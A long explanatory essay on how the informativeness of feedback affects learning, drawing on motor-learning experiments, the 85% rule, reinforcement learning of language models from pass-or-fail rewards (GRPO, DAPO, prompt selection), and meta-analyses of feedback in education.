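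The last two columns show a far bigger difference, which the researchers did not emphasise. For each student, they took the median of how far the six throws went past the target or fell short of it. The spread is the standard deviation of these medians across a group. Before practice it was over a metre in every group, so some students were throwing much too far and others much too short. Practice with direction reduced the spread by about three quarters, while hit-or-miss practice hardly changed it, so many students in the second group must still have been throwing much too far or too short. The hit rates don't show this because a throw that lands two metres away counts the same as one that lands just outside the target. The researchers' statistical test for distance didn't detect it either, because it compared the groups' typical positions, and long throws offset short ones.

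In this experiment, nearly all the advantage over hit-or-miss feedback came from the direction of the error, and adding the distance did not reduce the spread any further. But 24 throws is not much practice, and in Magill and Wood's experiment the size of the error became useful only over 100 attempts.

### Three kinds of feedback about a reach

Reaching experiments can isolate the effect of a graded score more easily than throwing experiments, because people who know how far a throw missed usually also know in which direction. The participant quickly moves the handle of a robotic arm towards a target while a screen hides their hand. A cursor normally shows where the hand is. The experimenter then rotates the cursor's path, so that moving the hand straight ahead sends the cursor off to one side, and the participant has to learn to aim to the other side. The experimenter can hide the cursor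 and give any other feedback instead.

A visible cursor gives a signed error, which shows the size and direction of the miss. A graded score can show how close the reach came to the target without showing which side it landed on. *Mechanisms of Human Motor Learning Do Not Function Independently* compares this kind of score to "hot" and "cold" in a children's game. A binary outcome shows only whether the reach hit the target.

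To see how much these differences could matter, suppose the right aim is one of ten directions, and the learner has a perfectly steady hand and a perfect memory, and guesses near the middle first.

| Feedback after each reach | Example | Most reaches needed to hit |
|---|---|---|
| Signed error | 12° too far left | 2 |
| Graded score without direction | 12° away | 3 |
| Direction only | too far left | 4 |
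| Hit or miss | miss | 10 |

A signed error gives both the size and direction of a miss, so the learner can correct the first miss at once. A graded score gives only the size, which leaves two possible aims, one on each side, and the learner may have to try both. Direction alone lets the learner discard about half of the remaining aims after each try, while hit-or-miss feedback rules out only one. All four kinds of feedback are accurate, but only hit-or-miss feedback is the same for every wrong aim.

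Real people need many more attempts because their hands are unsteady and they don't know that the cursor has rotated. Still, the table suggests that going from hit-or-miss feedback to a graded score should help them a lot, and that adding direction to the score should help less.

### Learning from hits and misses

People can learn a small, gradual change in a skill from hits and misses alone. *Learning from Sensory and Reward Prediction Errors during Motor Adaptation* (Izawa and Shadmehr, 2011) tested this by shifting the correct aim by one degree every 40 reaches, up to eight degrees. Seven people saw the cursor, and seven saw only an explosion when they hit the target. The cursor group changed their aim by 7.63° on average and the hit-or-miss group by 7.49°. A later group of 11 people, who saw the cursor for a fifth of a second at the end of each reach, changed their aim by a similar amount.

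This experiment can show whether people keep up, but not how fast they could have learned, because the experimenters set the pace. Each one-degree step was small compared with the six-degree-wide target, so someone who had been hitting the middle would still hit the target after the next step. Groups of seven are also too small to establish that the two kinds of feedback work equally well. The hit-or-miss group's reaches were more scattered and hit the target 76% of the time, compared with more than 95% for the cursor group.

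The groups had also learned different things. When Izawa and Shadmehr asked people to point to where their unseen right hand had been, the cursor group were now wrong by almost nine degrees. Their sense of where the hand was had shifted to match the cursor. The hit-or-miss group had changed their aim without this shift in perception.

Hit-or-miss feedback works less well when people have to learn a larger shift. In *The contribution of explicit processes to reinforcement-based motor learning*, Holland, Codol and Galea (2018) moved the correct aim by one degree every 20 reaches and counted any reach within about 5.7° of it as a hit. All ten people who faced a 15° shift learned it, but only 20 of the 30 who faced a 25° shift did. The other ten followed the shift at first, fell behind at 13° on average, and then drifted back towards their original aim even though they kept missing. In a follow-up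 with the same 25° shift, 10 of 15 people learned it, again two thirds.

Once these people had fallen behind, nearly every reach was a miss, whether slightly or badly wrong, so the feedback no longer distinguished between their reaches. They could not tell that they were drifting in the wrong direction. A graded score would have fallen as they drifted.

People who did learn the 25° shift relied heavily on deliberate aiming. When Holland and colleagues asked them to stop using any strategy, most of the change in their aim disappeared. In a second experiment, ten people had to remember a three-dimensional shape during each reach, and they did not learn the shift at all. So learning from hits and misses required attention, at least in this task.

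A large sudden shift should be harder still. Suppose a person's reaches scatter around their aim with a standard deviation of 5°, and a reach counts as a hit if it is within 6° of the correct aim. After a sudden 30° shift, the nearest hit is 24° from the person's usual aim, or almost five standard deviations. Fewer than one reach in a million would hit by chance, so the person would have to search much more widely before the feedback could help.

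Learning from right-or-wrong feedback is much easier when people know which way to adjust. In *Explicit learning based on reward prediction error facilitates agile motor adaptations*, Kunavar, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested sudden 30° rotations of a cursor, with a signal before every reach showing whether the cursor would rotate and in which direction. People who received only hit-or-miss feedback adapted about as well as people who saw the cursor or the final error, but the signal had already given them the direction. The experiment had no group without the signal, so it can't show how much the signal contributed. Each group also had only about eight people.

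Kunavar and colleagues then switched the direction of the shift at random from one reach to the next. The people who saw the cursor throughout now did worst. They couldn't switch between two automatic corrections quickly enough, whereas the other two groups could aim somewhere else. The most informative feedback had led to a kind of learning that was less useful when the task changed.

Hit-or-miss feedback also works less well when a movement can go wrong in several ways. *Correcting for natural visuo-proprioceptive matching errors based on reward* reports that people aligned an unseen hand with visible targets as well with hit-or-miss feedback as with a cursor, but it cites an experiment with a three-dimensional rotation in which people did not learn from hits and misses. In *Learning a reach trajectory based on binary reward feedback*, van der Kooij, van Mastrigt and colleagues (2021) observe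 that success-or-failure feedback is enough for some simple reaching tasks but not for others in which several features of the movement matter. A miss in such a task doesn't show which feature to change.

### A score without a direction

Nikooyan and Ahmed (2015), in *Reward feedback accelerates motor learning*, tested whether people could learn a sudden 30° shift from a graded score alone. Their 46 participants first practised normally, then made 450 reaches with the shift and 50 more after it ended. Nobody told them what the change would be. After each reach, some of them saw a score out of 1,000, which depended on θ, the angle between the reach and the correct aim:

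score = 1,000 × ((180 − |θ|) / 180)^a

The linear score uses a = 1 and the cubic score uses a = 3. A reach that is off by 30° scores 833 on the linear scale and 579 on the cubic one. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the angle counts, so errors of 30° to the left and right score the same.

A learner can still work out which way to adjust by comparing just two different reaches, provided they remember how the reaches differed. On the cubic scale, a reach 30° off target scores 579, while one 20° off scores 702 and one 40° off scores 471.

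Eleven people saw only the linear score, 11 saw only the cubic score, and 6 saw only the cursor. The other 18 saw the cursor and one of the scores. The table gives the average error at different stages for the three groups with one source of feedback.

| Feedback | Reaches 1–50 | Reaches 51–200 | Reaches 201–450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear score only | 19.1° | 9.4° | 5.5° |
| Cubic score only | 15.7° | 12.5° | 3.9° |
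| Cursor only | 12.2° | 6.8° | 3.3° |

Both score-only groups learned the shift more slowly than the people who saw the cursor, but in the last ten reaches their errors did not differ significantly from that group's. They were slower presumably in part because a score doesn't show direction, but the cursor also let people watch the whole movement, so the gap can't measure the value of direction alone. A lack of information can't fully explain the slow learning either, because the idealised learner needs three reaches with a graded score, while these people still had large errors after 50. They had to realise that something had changed, work out what the numbers meant and find a useful way to experiment.

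People given the cubic score made smaller errors than people given the linear score in the first 50 reaches, larger errors in the next 150, and smaller errors again after that. The cubic score changes by 11.6 points per degree when the reach is 30° out and by 16.7 near the target, while the linear score changes by 5.6 everywhere. If a steeper score always helped, the cubic group should have led throughout. Nikooyan and Ahmed's computer model of learning from rewards also predicted that the cubic group would stay ahead.

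The reversals may well be due to chance. Some people learned quickly while others took hundreds of reaches, so a few slow learners could have changed the average of a group of 11. Nikooyan and Ahmed report each difference as highly significant, but their margins of error, under 0.6°, seem too small for groups whose members varied so much. The margins probably reflect variation between reaches rather than between people. Their broader analysis, which did compare people, found no overall effect of the score's shape on error.

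There is also a theoretical reason to expect little difference. Both scores rank every reach in the same order, and apart from rounding, anyone who knew the two formulas could convert one score into the other, so they carry the same information. If the steeper score helps people, it must be because they notice larger changes in the score more easily or care about them more.

### Is a graded score better than hit or miss?

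Nikooyan and Ahmed had no group that received only hit-or-miss feedback, so their experiment can't show whether graded feedback works better. They expected hit-or-miss feedback to provide too little information for people to learn a large, sudden shift. Holland and colleagues' results make that plausible, because a third of the participants in their study failed to learn a 25° shift from hit-or-miss feedback even though the shift increased by only one degree at a time. But the two laboratories used different tasks and schedules, so the comparison is only suggestive.

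*The dissociable effects of punishment and reward on motor learning* (Galea, Mallia and colleagues, 2015) comes closest to a direct comparison. Its participants also learned a sudden 30° shift. One group of 14 lost more points, and so more money, the further they were from the target. Another group of eight received a binary penalty. Both groups learned faster than people who received random positive points, and the graded penalty had no detectable advantage over the binary one.

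Everyone in the experiment could see the cursor while learning, so they already knew the size and direction of each error, and a graded penalty gave them no new information. This result therefore doesn't show that grades don't matter. The penalties probably changed how strongly people responded to errors they could see. Galea and colleagues' other results support this explanation. Penalties worked just as well when no money was at stake, but random penalties did not help. Graded rewards did not speed up learning either, although they improved retention.

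Nikooyan and Ahmed, by contrast, found that adding a graded score to a visible cursor sped up learning. In the first 50 reaches, people who saw both learned about twice as fast as people who saw only the cursor, and a second experiment with 17 people gave a similar result. The two studies' results conflict on whether positive points help, and it is also uncertain whether penalties do. *Neural correlates of individual differences in motor learning under reinforcement contexts* compared rewards with penalties in 59 people and did not reproduce the finding that people learn faster under penalties. None of these results shows how much information a grade adds, because the cursor already gave people that information.

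None of the reaching studies described here gave one group a graded score and another hit-or-miss feedback. An experiment that did so, with a hidden cursor and a sudden shift, would settle the question. The existing studies do show that a graded score can be enough to learn a large shift, even if it doesn't indicate the direction of the error, and that hit-or-miss feedback often fails once a learner has stopped hitting the target. The case for graded feedback is therefore strongest for learners who are far from success. There is little evidence that it helps people who already hit the target fairly often.

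### Steepness without grades

Even when feedback is only right or wrong, learning can depend on how steeply the chance of success rises as people adjust their actions. In *The gradient of the reinforcement landscape influences sensorimotor learning*, Cashaback, Lao and colleagues (2019) had 80 people reach for a target without seeing their hand. Every successful reach earned the same reward, and the probability of success rose as people aimed further to one side. It rose steeply for half of them and gently for the other half. The researchers scaled the slopes to how much each person's reaches naturally varied, so that having steadier hands did not make the task easier or harder.

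The steep group learned faster. Of its 40 people, 37 moved their aim clearly towards the better side, compared with 29 of the 40 in the gentle group. The researchers fitted a model to the data and estimated that it took about 28 reaches on the steep slope and 50 on the gentle one to make about 63% of the eventual change (the time constant). In a second experiment, 40 people started at a low point with a steep slope on one side and a gentle slope on the other. Twenty-six went up the steep side, nine went up the gentle side and five did neither.

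This is better evidence than the comparison of linear and cubic scores. The groups were larger, and every reward was the same size, so the result can't depend on how people felt about 579 points compared with 833. Cashaback and colleagues suggest that this and differences in people's natural scatter may explain Nikooyan and Ahmed's inconsistent results.

Steepness also changes how much information these rewards carry. The formula for the information in a test question, the slope squared divided by P(1 − P), applies here too, where P is the chance of success. Suppose two aims one degree apart succeed 50% and 52% of the time. A learner would need thousands of attempts to be reasonably sure which was better. If the rates were 50% and 54%, about a quarter as many would be enough. If the angle alone determined the score, one attempt at each aim would show which was better, whether the slope was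 shallow or steep.

Cashaback and colleagues' model learns without estimating these chances. After a success, it moves its aim part of the way towards the reach that succeeded. After a miss, it keeps its aim but scatters the next reach more widely. Better reaches succeed more often, so the aim gradually moves in the right direction, and it moves faster where the chance of success rises more steeply. Each reach in this experiment was scored only as a hit or a miss, but the success rate was graded, and people could learn from it because they received both hits and misses.

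## How often must a learner fail for pass-or-fail feedback to teach?

The entropy and variance of a pass-or-fail verdict are highest when a learner passes half the time, and both fall as the pass rate rises above that. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing.

| Success rate | Variance | Entropy | Chance that eight attempts all get the same verdict |
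|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 bit | 0.8% |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.72 bits | 17% |
| 95% | 0.048 | 0.29 bits | 66% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.08 bits | 92% |

The values in the table stay the same if success and failure are swapped, so a learner who succeeds 5% of the time gets as little information from each verdict as one who succeeds 95% of the time. Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% reduces the entropy by only about a quarter, but raising it from 80% to 95% removes more than half of what is left. A teacher therefore has a fairly wide range to aim for. However, these figures don't account for effort, and people who fail half the time might become discouraged. Some writers on teaching and coaching recommend 80% success for that reason.

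### Circles in a museum

In *Enforcing a high success percentage interferes with reward-based motor learning*, van der Kooij, van Mastrigt and colleagues (2026) compared targets of 50% and 80% success. They expected 50% to be better for learning and 80% for motivation. They recruited 267 visitors to a science museum, aged 7 to 58. Each visitor drew 80 circles on a tablet as noses for a cartoon bear, with the drawing hand behind a curtain. Visitors were not told that the right size was twice the average of their first five circles. After each circle, they saw only a happy or a sad mouth.

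The computer compared each circle's error with the same person's previous ten. In one group, a circle passed if its error was below the median of those ten, which should give about 50% success. In the high-success group, it passed if its error was below the 80th percentile. By the last five circles, the 50% group had enlarged their circles by 0.52 of the original size and the high-success group by 0.40, where 1 would be the full doubling. Motivation averaged 3.8 out of 5 in both groups, but the high-success group felt less nervous.

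People also varied their circles more after a failure. In the 50% group, the typical change from one circle to the next was 23% after a failure and 12% after a success. In the high-success group, it was 19% and 12%. So the high-success group had fewer failures to prompt a change, and typically changed their circles less after a failure.

The high-success group succeeded only 72% of the time, which still gives 0.86 bits per verdict, close to the maximum of 1 bit. The pass criterion may matter more. For the typical person in this group, a circle could be 6% smaller than the ones they had started with and still pass. The stricter criterion typically required a circle at least 18% larger than the starting ones. A pass in the high-success group therefore gave little information about whether the circles should grow, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this from the effect of succeeding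 more often.

The groups were not fully comparable either. Of the 134 people in the 50% group, 102 had taken part in an earlier study, while everyone in the high-success group took part later. The task lasted about five minutes and had no retention test.

In *That looks easy!* (Parma, Bacelar and colleagues, 2023), 80 people played 50 or 100 shots of miniature shuffleboard, with either a large or a small success zone around the target, and were tested a day later. The large zone made people more confident, but they were no more accurate during practice or the next day. The players could presumably see where each disc stopped, so the zone would have added little information. The result is therefore better evidence about confidence than about how often a learner should fail.

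### The 85% rule

A well-known calculation gives a much higher best success rate. *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning* (Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues, 2019) considers a learner that sorts examples into two classes, such as patches of dots drifting left or right. An example's strength Δ is how clearly it belongs to its class. The learner perceives this strength plus random noise, and the learner's skill β is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, the chance of a correct answer is Φ(βΔ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

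Extra skill raises this chance at the rate

∂Φ(βΔ)/∂β = Δφ(βΔ), where φ(x) = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π)

A learner that adjusts itself in proportion to this slope, as neural networks roughly do, improves fastest on examples where the slope is steepest. The slope is shallow when Δ is close to zero, because the answer is down to chance whatever the learner's skill, and when Δ is very large, because the learner is already right. It peaks where 1 − β²Δ² = 0, so the best examples have Δ = 1/β, which is the standard deviation of the noise. The learner gets Φ(1), or 84%, of these examples right. As its skill grows, it needs harder examples, but the best success rate stays the same.

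By the same formula, a learner with a 75% success rate improves 89% as fast as one at the optimum, one with a 95% success rate improves 70% as fast, and one with a 50% success rate doesn't improve at all. The exact optimum depends on the noise, and two noise distributions with more extreme errors put it at 82% and 75%. Wilson and colleagues tested the rule only in simulations, not on people. They simulated two small neural networks, one of which sorted handwritten digits, and a model of how monkeys learn to judge moving dots.

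In this calculation, which has two classes, a learner gets a 50% success rate by guessing at examples that contain no usable signal. In the museum, someone guessing the size of a circle could be wrong nearly every time, so a 50% success rate there can mean that they have made substantial progress.

The two kinds of learner also get different information from a mistake. A neural network that sorts digits sees the right label after every attempt, so it gets a full correction however often it fails. Its error rate matters only because it indicates how much signal the examples contain. A person looking for a rewarded action learns from a failure only that one of many actions did not work. They need some successes to copy, and some failures to give them a reason to prefer one action to another.

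The monkey model learns best when about 85% of its answers are correct, even though its only feedback is a reward for correct answers. It chooses between two possible answers, so a missing reward shows that the other answer was right. By contrast, a sad mouth does not show what size a circle should be, and a mark of zero does not show how to solve a mathematics problem.

Van der Kooij and colleagues explain the disagreement differently. Wilson's calculation treats learning as a reduction in noise, whereas the circle experiment measured a change in average size. Failures make people vary their movements, which helps them find a new size but makes them less consistent. Both explanations could be right, and neither shows that 50% or 85% is a general rule for human learning.

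### Practice with almost no errors

Some coaches and therapists try to prevent almost all errors, usually by starting with a very easy version of a task and slowly making it harder. They think errors make people think consciously about their movements, which overloads working memory. If this "errorless" practice worked best, that would seem to be evidence against aiming for frequent failure.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of errorless motor learning* (Wong, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 experiments with 1,509 people, on tasks including golf putting, dart throwing and fitting an artificial leg. It measures the benefit of errorless learning in standard deviations, so 0.5 means the errorless group's average was half a standard deviation better than the comparison group's.

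For success rates and task completion, the average benefit was 0.51, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.31 to 1.32, so the true effect could be large or slightly harmful. For accuracy, such as distance from a target, the average benefit was 0.85. It fell to 0.36 when the reviewers left out two studies with a high risk of bias, but remained statistically significant. The clearest gains were in people with impairments, such as children with intellectual disabilities, and there was no reliable gain in young adults. Wong and colleagues rate the certainty of all this evidence as low or very low.

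These results are only weak evidence against the p(1 − p) argument, because most of the learners got more feedback than pass or fail. A golfer, for example, can see how far a putt missed, even when misses are rare. Errorless practice also changes the task, whereas the museum experiment changed only the criterion for passing. The review does suggest that the best failure rate for people depends on more than how much information the feedback gives, particularly when they find errors hard to process.

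### When every answer gets the same reward

A language model trained with verifiable rewards is in much the same position as the museum visitors. It has to find answers that pass, and a failure does not reveal the right one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. If the whole group passes or the whole group fails, the model learns nothing from the rewards, as with the five essays that all passed. For a group of G answers, the chance of this is

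p^G + (1 − p)^G

With eight answers per group, the share of groups that teach the model nothing is 0.8% at a success rate of 50%, 17% at 80% and 66% at 95% (last column of the table above). On a problem that the model solves one time in a hundred, the share is 92%.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports training a model only on 190 mathematics problems that it had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, leaving the penalty for drifting from the starting model as the main influence on training.

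In mixed groups, the effect of the success rate depends on how the method scales advantages. If each advantage is simply the reward minus the group's average, the squared advantages in a group add up to (G − 1)p(1 − p) on average, so the museum formula applies exactly. But GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. One correct answer among eight then gets an advantage of about +2.5 and each wrong one about −0.35. If four are correct, the advantages are about +0.94 and −0.94. *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) shows that, with this division, the squares add up to G − 1 in any mixed group.

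With this scaling, the success rate matters only because it affects how often groups are mixed. At 80% success, 83% of groups of eight are mixed, so these prompts are nearly as useful as those at 50%. At 95%, only 34% are mixed. However, the sum of squares measures how strongly training changes the model, and a large change is not necessarily an improvement. Other theoretical work also favours intermediate success rates. *SPEED-RL* (2025) shows that random noise swamps the training signal when success rates are close to 0% or 100%.

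### Throwing out uniform groups

*DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, popularized a simple remedy. The researchers noticed that as their model improved, it got more prompts right on all of its attempts, so fewer prompts in each batch helped it learn. They began generating answers to extra prompts and discarding every prompt whose answers all passed or all failed, until the batch was full.

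Their model's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition mathematics exam, rose from 42% to 50% when they added this filter. The filter was the last of several changes that together raised the score from 30%, and it made the largest single difference. But the researchers added each change on top of the earlier ones, so the filter might have helped less, or more, without them. It required the model to produce more answers, but the model reached the same performance sooner because it needed fewer training steps.

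*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports the opposite, that the filter hindered further improvement after accuracy peaked at about step 75. But the filter it describes can remove the correct answers to a prompt and keep the wrong ones. DAPO keeps or discards the whole group of answers to a prompt, so the paper may have tested a different filter.

The filter also does little for the hardest problems. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that with a fixed number of answers per prompt, hard problems nearly always produce uniform groups, which the filter removes. Its method gives these problems more attempts. For a problem with a 1% success rate, eight answers give a mixed group 8% of the time, while 100 answers do so 63% of the time. This takes a lot of computation. According to a formula in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), getting at least one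 success and one failure on a problem with success rate p takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average, which is 3 at a 50% success rate and 100 at 1%.

Even when a hard problem passes the filter, training may give too little weight to the rare correct answer. Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, doubled the advantage of correct answers whenever fewer than half the answers in a group were correct. On two models, average accuracy across seven mathematics benchmarks was about five points higher with this change than with the best alternative they tested.

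Their explanation is less convincing than their result. They calculate that with eight answers and a 10% success rate, the filter makes the average penalty for a wrong answer 1.92 times as large, while hardly changing the average reward for a correct one. But the average penalty grows only because the filter removes all-wrong groups, whose penalties were zero. The filter doesn't change the advantages in the groups it keeps. The gain may instead come from giving rare successes more weight.

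### Choosing prompts in advance

Predicting which prompts will give mixed results before generating any answers uses less compute. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) favoured questions with a high variance of success, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. Across several models and datasets, this gave higher final accuracy and could do so in a third of the training steps.

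*Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) compared target success rates for selecting prompts on a number puzzle. Aiming for 50% worked better than aiming for 30% or 70%. The 70% target filled batches with prompts that the model always solved, and the 30% target selected too many that it never solved. If the predicted success rates had been exact, all eight attempts at a prompt would have had the same result only 6% of the time at the 30% or 70% target. Prediction errors therefore probably caused most of the problem, and a 50% target leaves the most room for them.

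It may be best to start with problems the model fails more than 50% of the time, because the model improves during training. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) trained three models on different tenths of a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the ranges of their results.

| Problems used for training | Gain in test accuracy, in points | Share of steps with mixed results |
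|---|---|---|
| Easiest tenth | 3–15 | 4–8% |
| Middling | 24–29 | 19–25% |
| Random tenth | 29–36 | 18–22% |
| Hardest tenth | 34–39 | 30–40% |

The models soon solved the easy problems every time, while they kept both succeeding and failing on the hard ones. But training on the hardest tenth beat training on a random tenth by only one to five points, so avoiding easy problems mattered much more than choosing the hardest ones. A fourth model, which started out weaker, gained 37 points from the easiest tenth and 40 from the hardest. Even on the easiest problems, it had mixed results in 21% of steps.

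More mixed groups do not guarantee a better model. Sha and colleagues used a smaller model's success rates to guess which prompts would suit a larger one. Across 16 training runs, this more than halved the share of uniform groups in the first ten steps, compared with starting without guesses. Final accuracy was only 0.7 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. The advantage was mainly in the early steps, because the method that started without guesses soon learned which prompts to choose. Adding the guesses to DAPO's filter reduced the number of generated answers by 10.6% and left accuracy unchanged.

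*Where Groups Split* (2026) notes that avoiding prompts the model has already solved can take away practice on problems that are still in the test. Its method therefore continues to draw some prompts at random.

Difficulty is also hard to measure. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) repeatedly listed the prompts that a small model solved no more than 10% of the time. With 8 to 16 attempts per prompt, only 63% to 73% of the prompts that appeared on either of two lists appeared on both. They estimate that 90% agreement would take 242 attempts per prompt.

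They also re-examined a set of hard prompts that earlier researchers had called "unlearnable" because the model sometimes solved them but hardly improved. The model did improve on them, about a third as fast as on ordinary learnable prompts. Another 218 prompts had no successes in at least one training run, but the model later solved 116 of them at least once in 128 attempts.

### Learning from prompts the model never solves

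A pass-or-fail check can't rank eight wrong answers, so any method that learns from them needs another source of information. One source is the model's earlier correct answers. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) describes saving these answers. When every new answer to a prompt is wrong, a saved answer replaces one of them, so the group again has both correct and wrong answers. This can't help with a problem that the model has never solved.

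Other methods use the model's uncertainty. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compares several, including one called LENS, which penalises a wrong answer more heavily the more confident the model was in it. Wrong answers then get different penalties, but a confident answer with one slip is penalised more than a hesitant one that makes no sense, even though it may be much closer to correct.

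When all of a model's answers to a prompt fail, a stronger teacher model can supply a correct solution. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) adds training on the teacher's correct solutions for these prompts. Its loss has the same effect as giving every token of the teacher's solution an advantage of +1. Like the network that sees the right label for every digit, the model doesn't have to find a rewarded answer by itself, so it can learn from a problem even when its success rate is zero.

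Wrong answers that get the same mark may still differ in useful ways. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) examined a model's failed answers to problems it had not yet solved. The model's uncertainty was concentrated near the start of failed answers to problems it later began to solve, but not in failed answers to problems it never solved. According to the paper, the remaining difficulty is giving graded credit to these failures without destabilising the rest of training.

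## Do students learn more from grades, corrections or explanations?

A language model that fails every attempt at a problem can still learn from a stronger model's correct solution. Teachers do something similar when they write the right answer beside a wrong one, and they often explain the mistake as well. Suppose a pupil adds 1/3 and 1/4 and gets 2/7. The teacher can mark the answer wrong, correct it to 7/12, or explain that the pupil added the tops and bottoms separately and should have turned both fractions into twelfths first.

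All three responses are accurate. From the verdict, the pupil learns only that 2/7 is wrong. The correction gives the answer to this sum, but the pupil may make the same mistake with 2/5 + 1/3 the next day, whereas the explanation helps with both sums.

On a true-or-false question, a correction adds nothing to a verdict of right or wrong. But if a student guesses blindly among four options, the verdict provides 0.81 bits of information on average, while the correct answer provides 2 bits.

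### Verdicts, corrections and explanations

Many researchers have compared these kinds of feedback in lessons on computers, where every student in a group gets the same kind. Van der Kleij, Feskens and Eggen (2015), in *Effects of Feedback in a Computer-Based Learning Environment on Students' Learning Outcomes*, combined 70 results from 40 such studies. They expressed each result as an effect size, the benefit in standard deviations, as the review of errorless practice did. The last two columns of the table show what their averages would mean on an exam whose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 marks.

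| Feedback | Average effect size | Gain in marks | Share of the comparison group that the average student would beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.05 | 0.5 | 52% |
| Correct answer | 0.32 | 3.2 | 63% |
| Explanation | 0.49 | 4.9 | 69% |

This is the order we would expect from the fractions example. Explanations also had their clearest advantage in tests of higher-order learning, such as applying an idea to a new problem, where knowing the answer to an old question helps least. Van der Kleij and colleagues report that the benefits were larger in mathematics than in science, social science or languages, and larger for older students than for schoolchildren.

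The individual results ranged from −0.78 to 2.29, so some groups did much worse with feedback and others did much better. The three averages also come from partly different experiments. The 70 results came from 40 studies, so at most 15 studies could have tried all three kinds of feedback. Differences in the students or the tests may therefore explain part of the gaps between the averages.

Randomly assigning students to different kinds of feedback avoids this problem. Van der Kleij, Eggen and colleagues did this at a Dutch higher education institute in *Effects of feedback in a computer-based assessment for learning* (2012). Two groups got the correct answers with explanations, one immediately and the other after a delay, and a third group got only delayed verdicts. The groups did not differ significantly on a later test. This result doesn't refute the average, because an experiment needs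 about 80 students per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.44, the gap between explanations and verdicts in the table.

Verdicts may still be useful despite the average of 0.05. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors*, a newer study of digital feedback, Brummer, de Boer and colleagues (2024) conclude that even simple feedback, such as whether an answer was right, works better than none.

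### How far the averages vary

*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020), the largest recent meta-analysis, covers classrooms as well as computers. It combined 994 effects from 435 studies with about 61,000 participants. The average effect was 0.55 standard deviations, and 0.48 without 35 extreme values. Some of the extreme values came from an earlier review of music as a reward for learning, which listed one effect of almost 12 standard deviations. Wisniewski and colleagues could not work out from the original paper how the reviewer had arrived at that figure.

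About 17% of the effects were negative. If the effects followed a bell curve around 0.55, their standard deviation would be about 0.58, roughly as large as the average itself. Wisniewski and colleagues estimate that more than 80% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than the chance scatter of small studies. A teacher therefore can't expect any particular kind of feedback to produce a gain of 0.48.

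They also give averages by type of feedback for 319 of the effects. Rewards and punishments, which carry little information about the task, averaged 0.24, while "corrective" feedback averaged 0.46 and "high-information" feedback averaged 0.99. They conclude that feedback works better when it contains more information.

These categories make that conclusion less certain. The corrective category includes both verdicts and correct answers, so it can't separate their effects. Feedback counted as high-information only if it also helped students monitor their attention, emotions or motivation while they worked. The increase from 0.46 to 0.99 may therefore come as much from this help with self-monitoring as from better information about mistakes. The 0.99 estimate is also based on only 42 effects, which varied widely.

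The averages are probably too high as well. Studies with a control group had an average effect of 0.42. The average was 0.63 in studies that tested the same students before and after feedback, but those students would have improved somewhat anyway. Effects in journal articles averaged 0.49 and those in dissertations 0.36, probably because journals are less likely to publish disappointing results.

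### When feedback makes people worse

An earlier meta-analysis, *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996), pooled 607 effects from 131 studies, including some outside education. Feedback improved performance by about 0.4 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the interventions lowered it. Neither chance nor whether the feedback reported success or failure could explain so many negative results.

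This is hard to explain if feedback only provides information, because a learner who is free to ignore true information should not, on average, do worse for having it. But people can misuse accurate feedback, for example by changing a good technique after one unlucky throw, and reading it takes time they could spend practising. Kluger and DeNisi proposed that it can also draw their attention to the wrong place.

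In their theory, a person's attention moves among three levels. At the lowest, people think about the details of the task, such as how to turn thirds into twelfths. At the middle level, they think about how well they are doing and how hard to try. At the highest, they think about wider concerns, including what the result implies about them as a person. Feedback becomes less effective as it draws attention away from the task and towards the self. A pupil will probably think about fractions after hearing that one needs converting, but may think about their rank after hearing that they came 24th out of 30.

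Kluger and DeNisi supported the theory by comparing studies whose feedback was likely to direct attention to different levels. But such studies usually differ in other ways too. Kluger and DeNisi called the theory preliminary and said that feedback's effects also depend on features of the task that nobody yet understood well. Testing the theory properly requires an experiment that gives people the same information about the task, with and without something that draws their attention to themselves.

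### Comments, grades and both together

Ruth Butler, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, had already run such an experiment. In *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation* (1988), she randomly assigned 12 Israeli school classes of pupils aged about 11 or 12 to receive comments, grades or both. She analysed the results of 132 pupils whose school marks put them in the top or bottom quarter of their class, with 22 high achievers and 22 low achievers for each kind of feedback.

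The pupils did two kinds of task in each of three sessions. One was to make words from a set of letters, with one point for a short word and two for a long one. The other was to think of ideas, such as uses for an object, and was scored on the number, variety and originality of the answers. At the second session, two days after the first, the pupils got feedback on their earlier work and did new tasks, expecting more feedback of the same kind. They got that feedback at the third session, three hours later, and then did a last set of tasks. Butler's assistants told them nobody would evaluate this last set.

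Each comment was one sentence that praised the pupil for thinking of quite a few words or ideas and then suggested one improvement, such as trying for more long words. Grades ran from 40 to 99, and Butler fitted them to a bell curve. The pupils knew their grades showed how they had done compared with their classmates.

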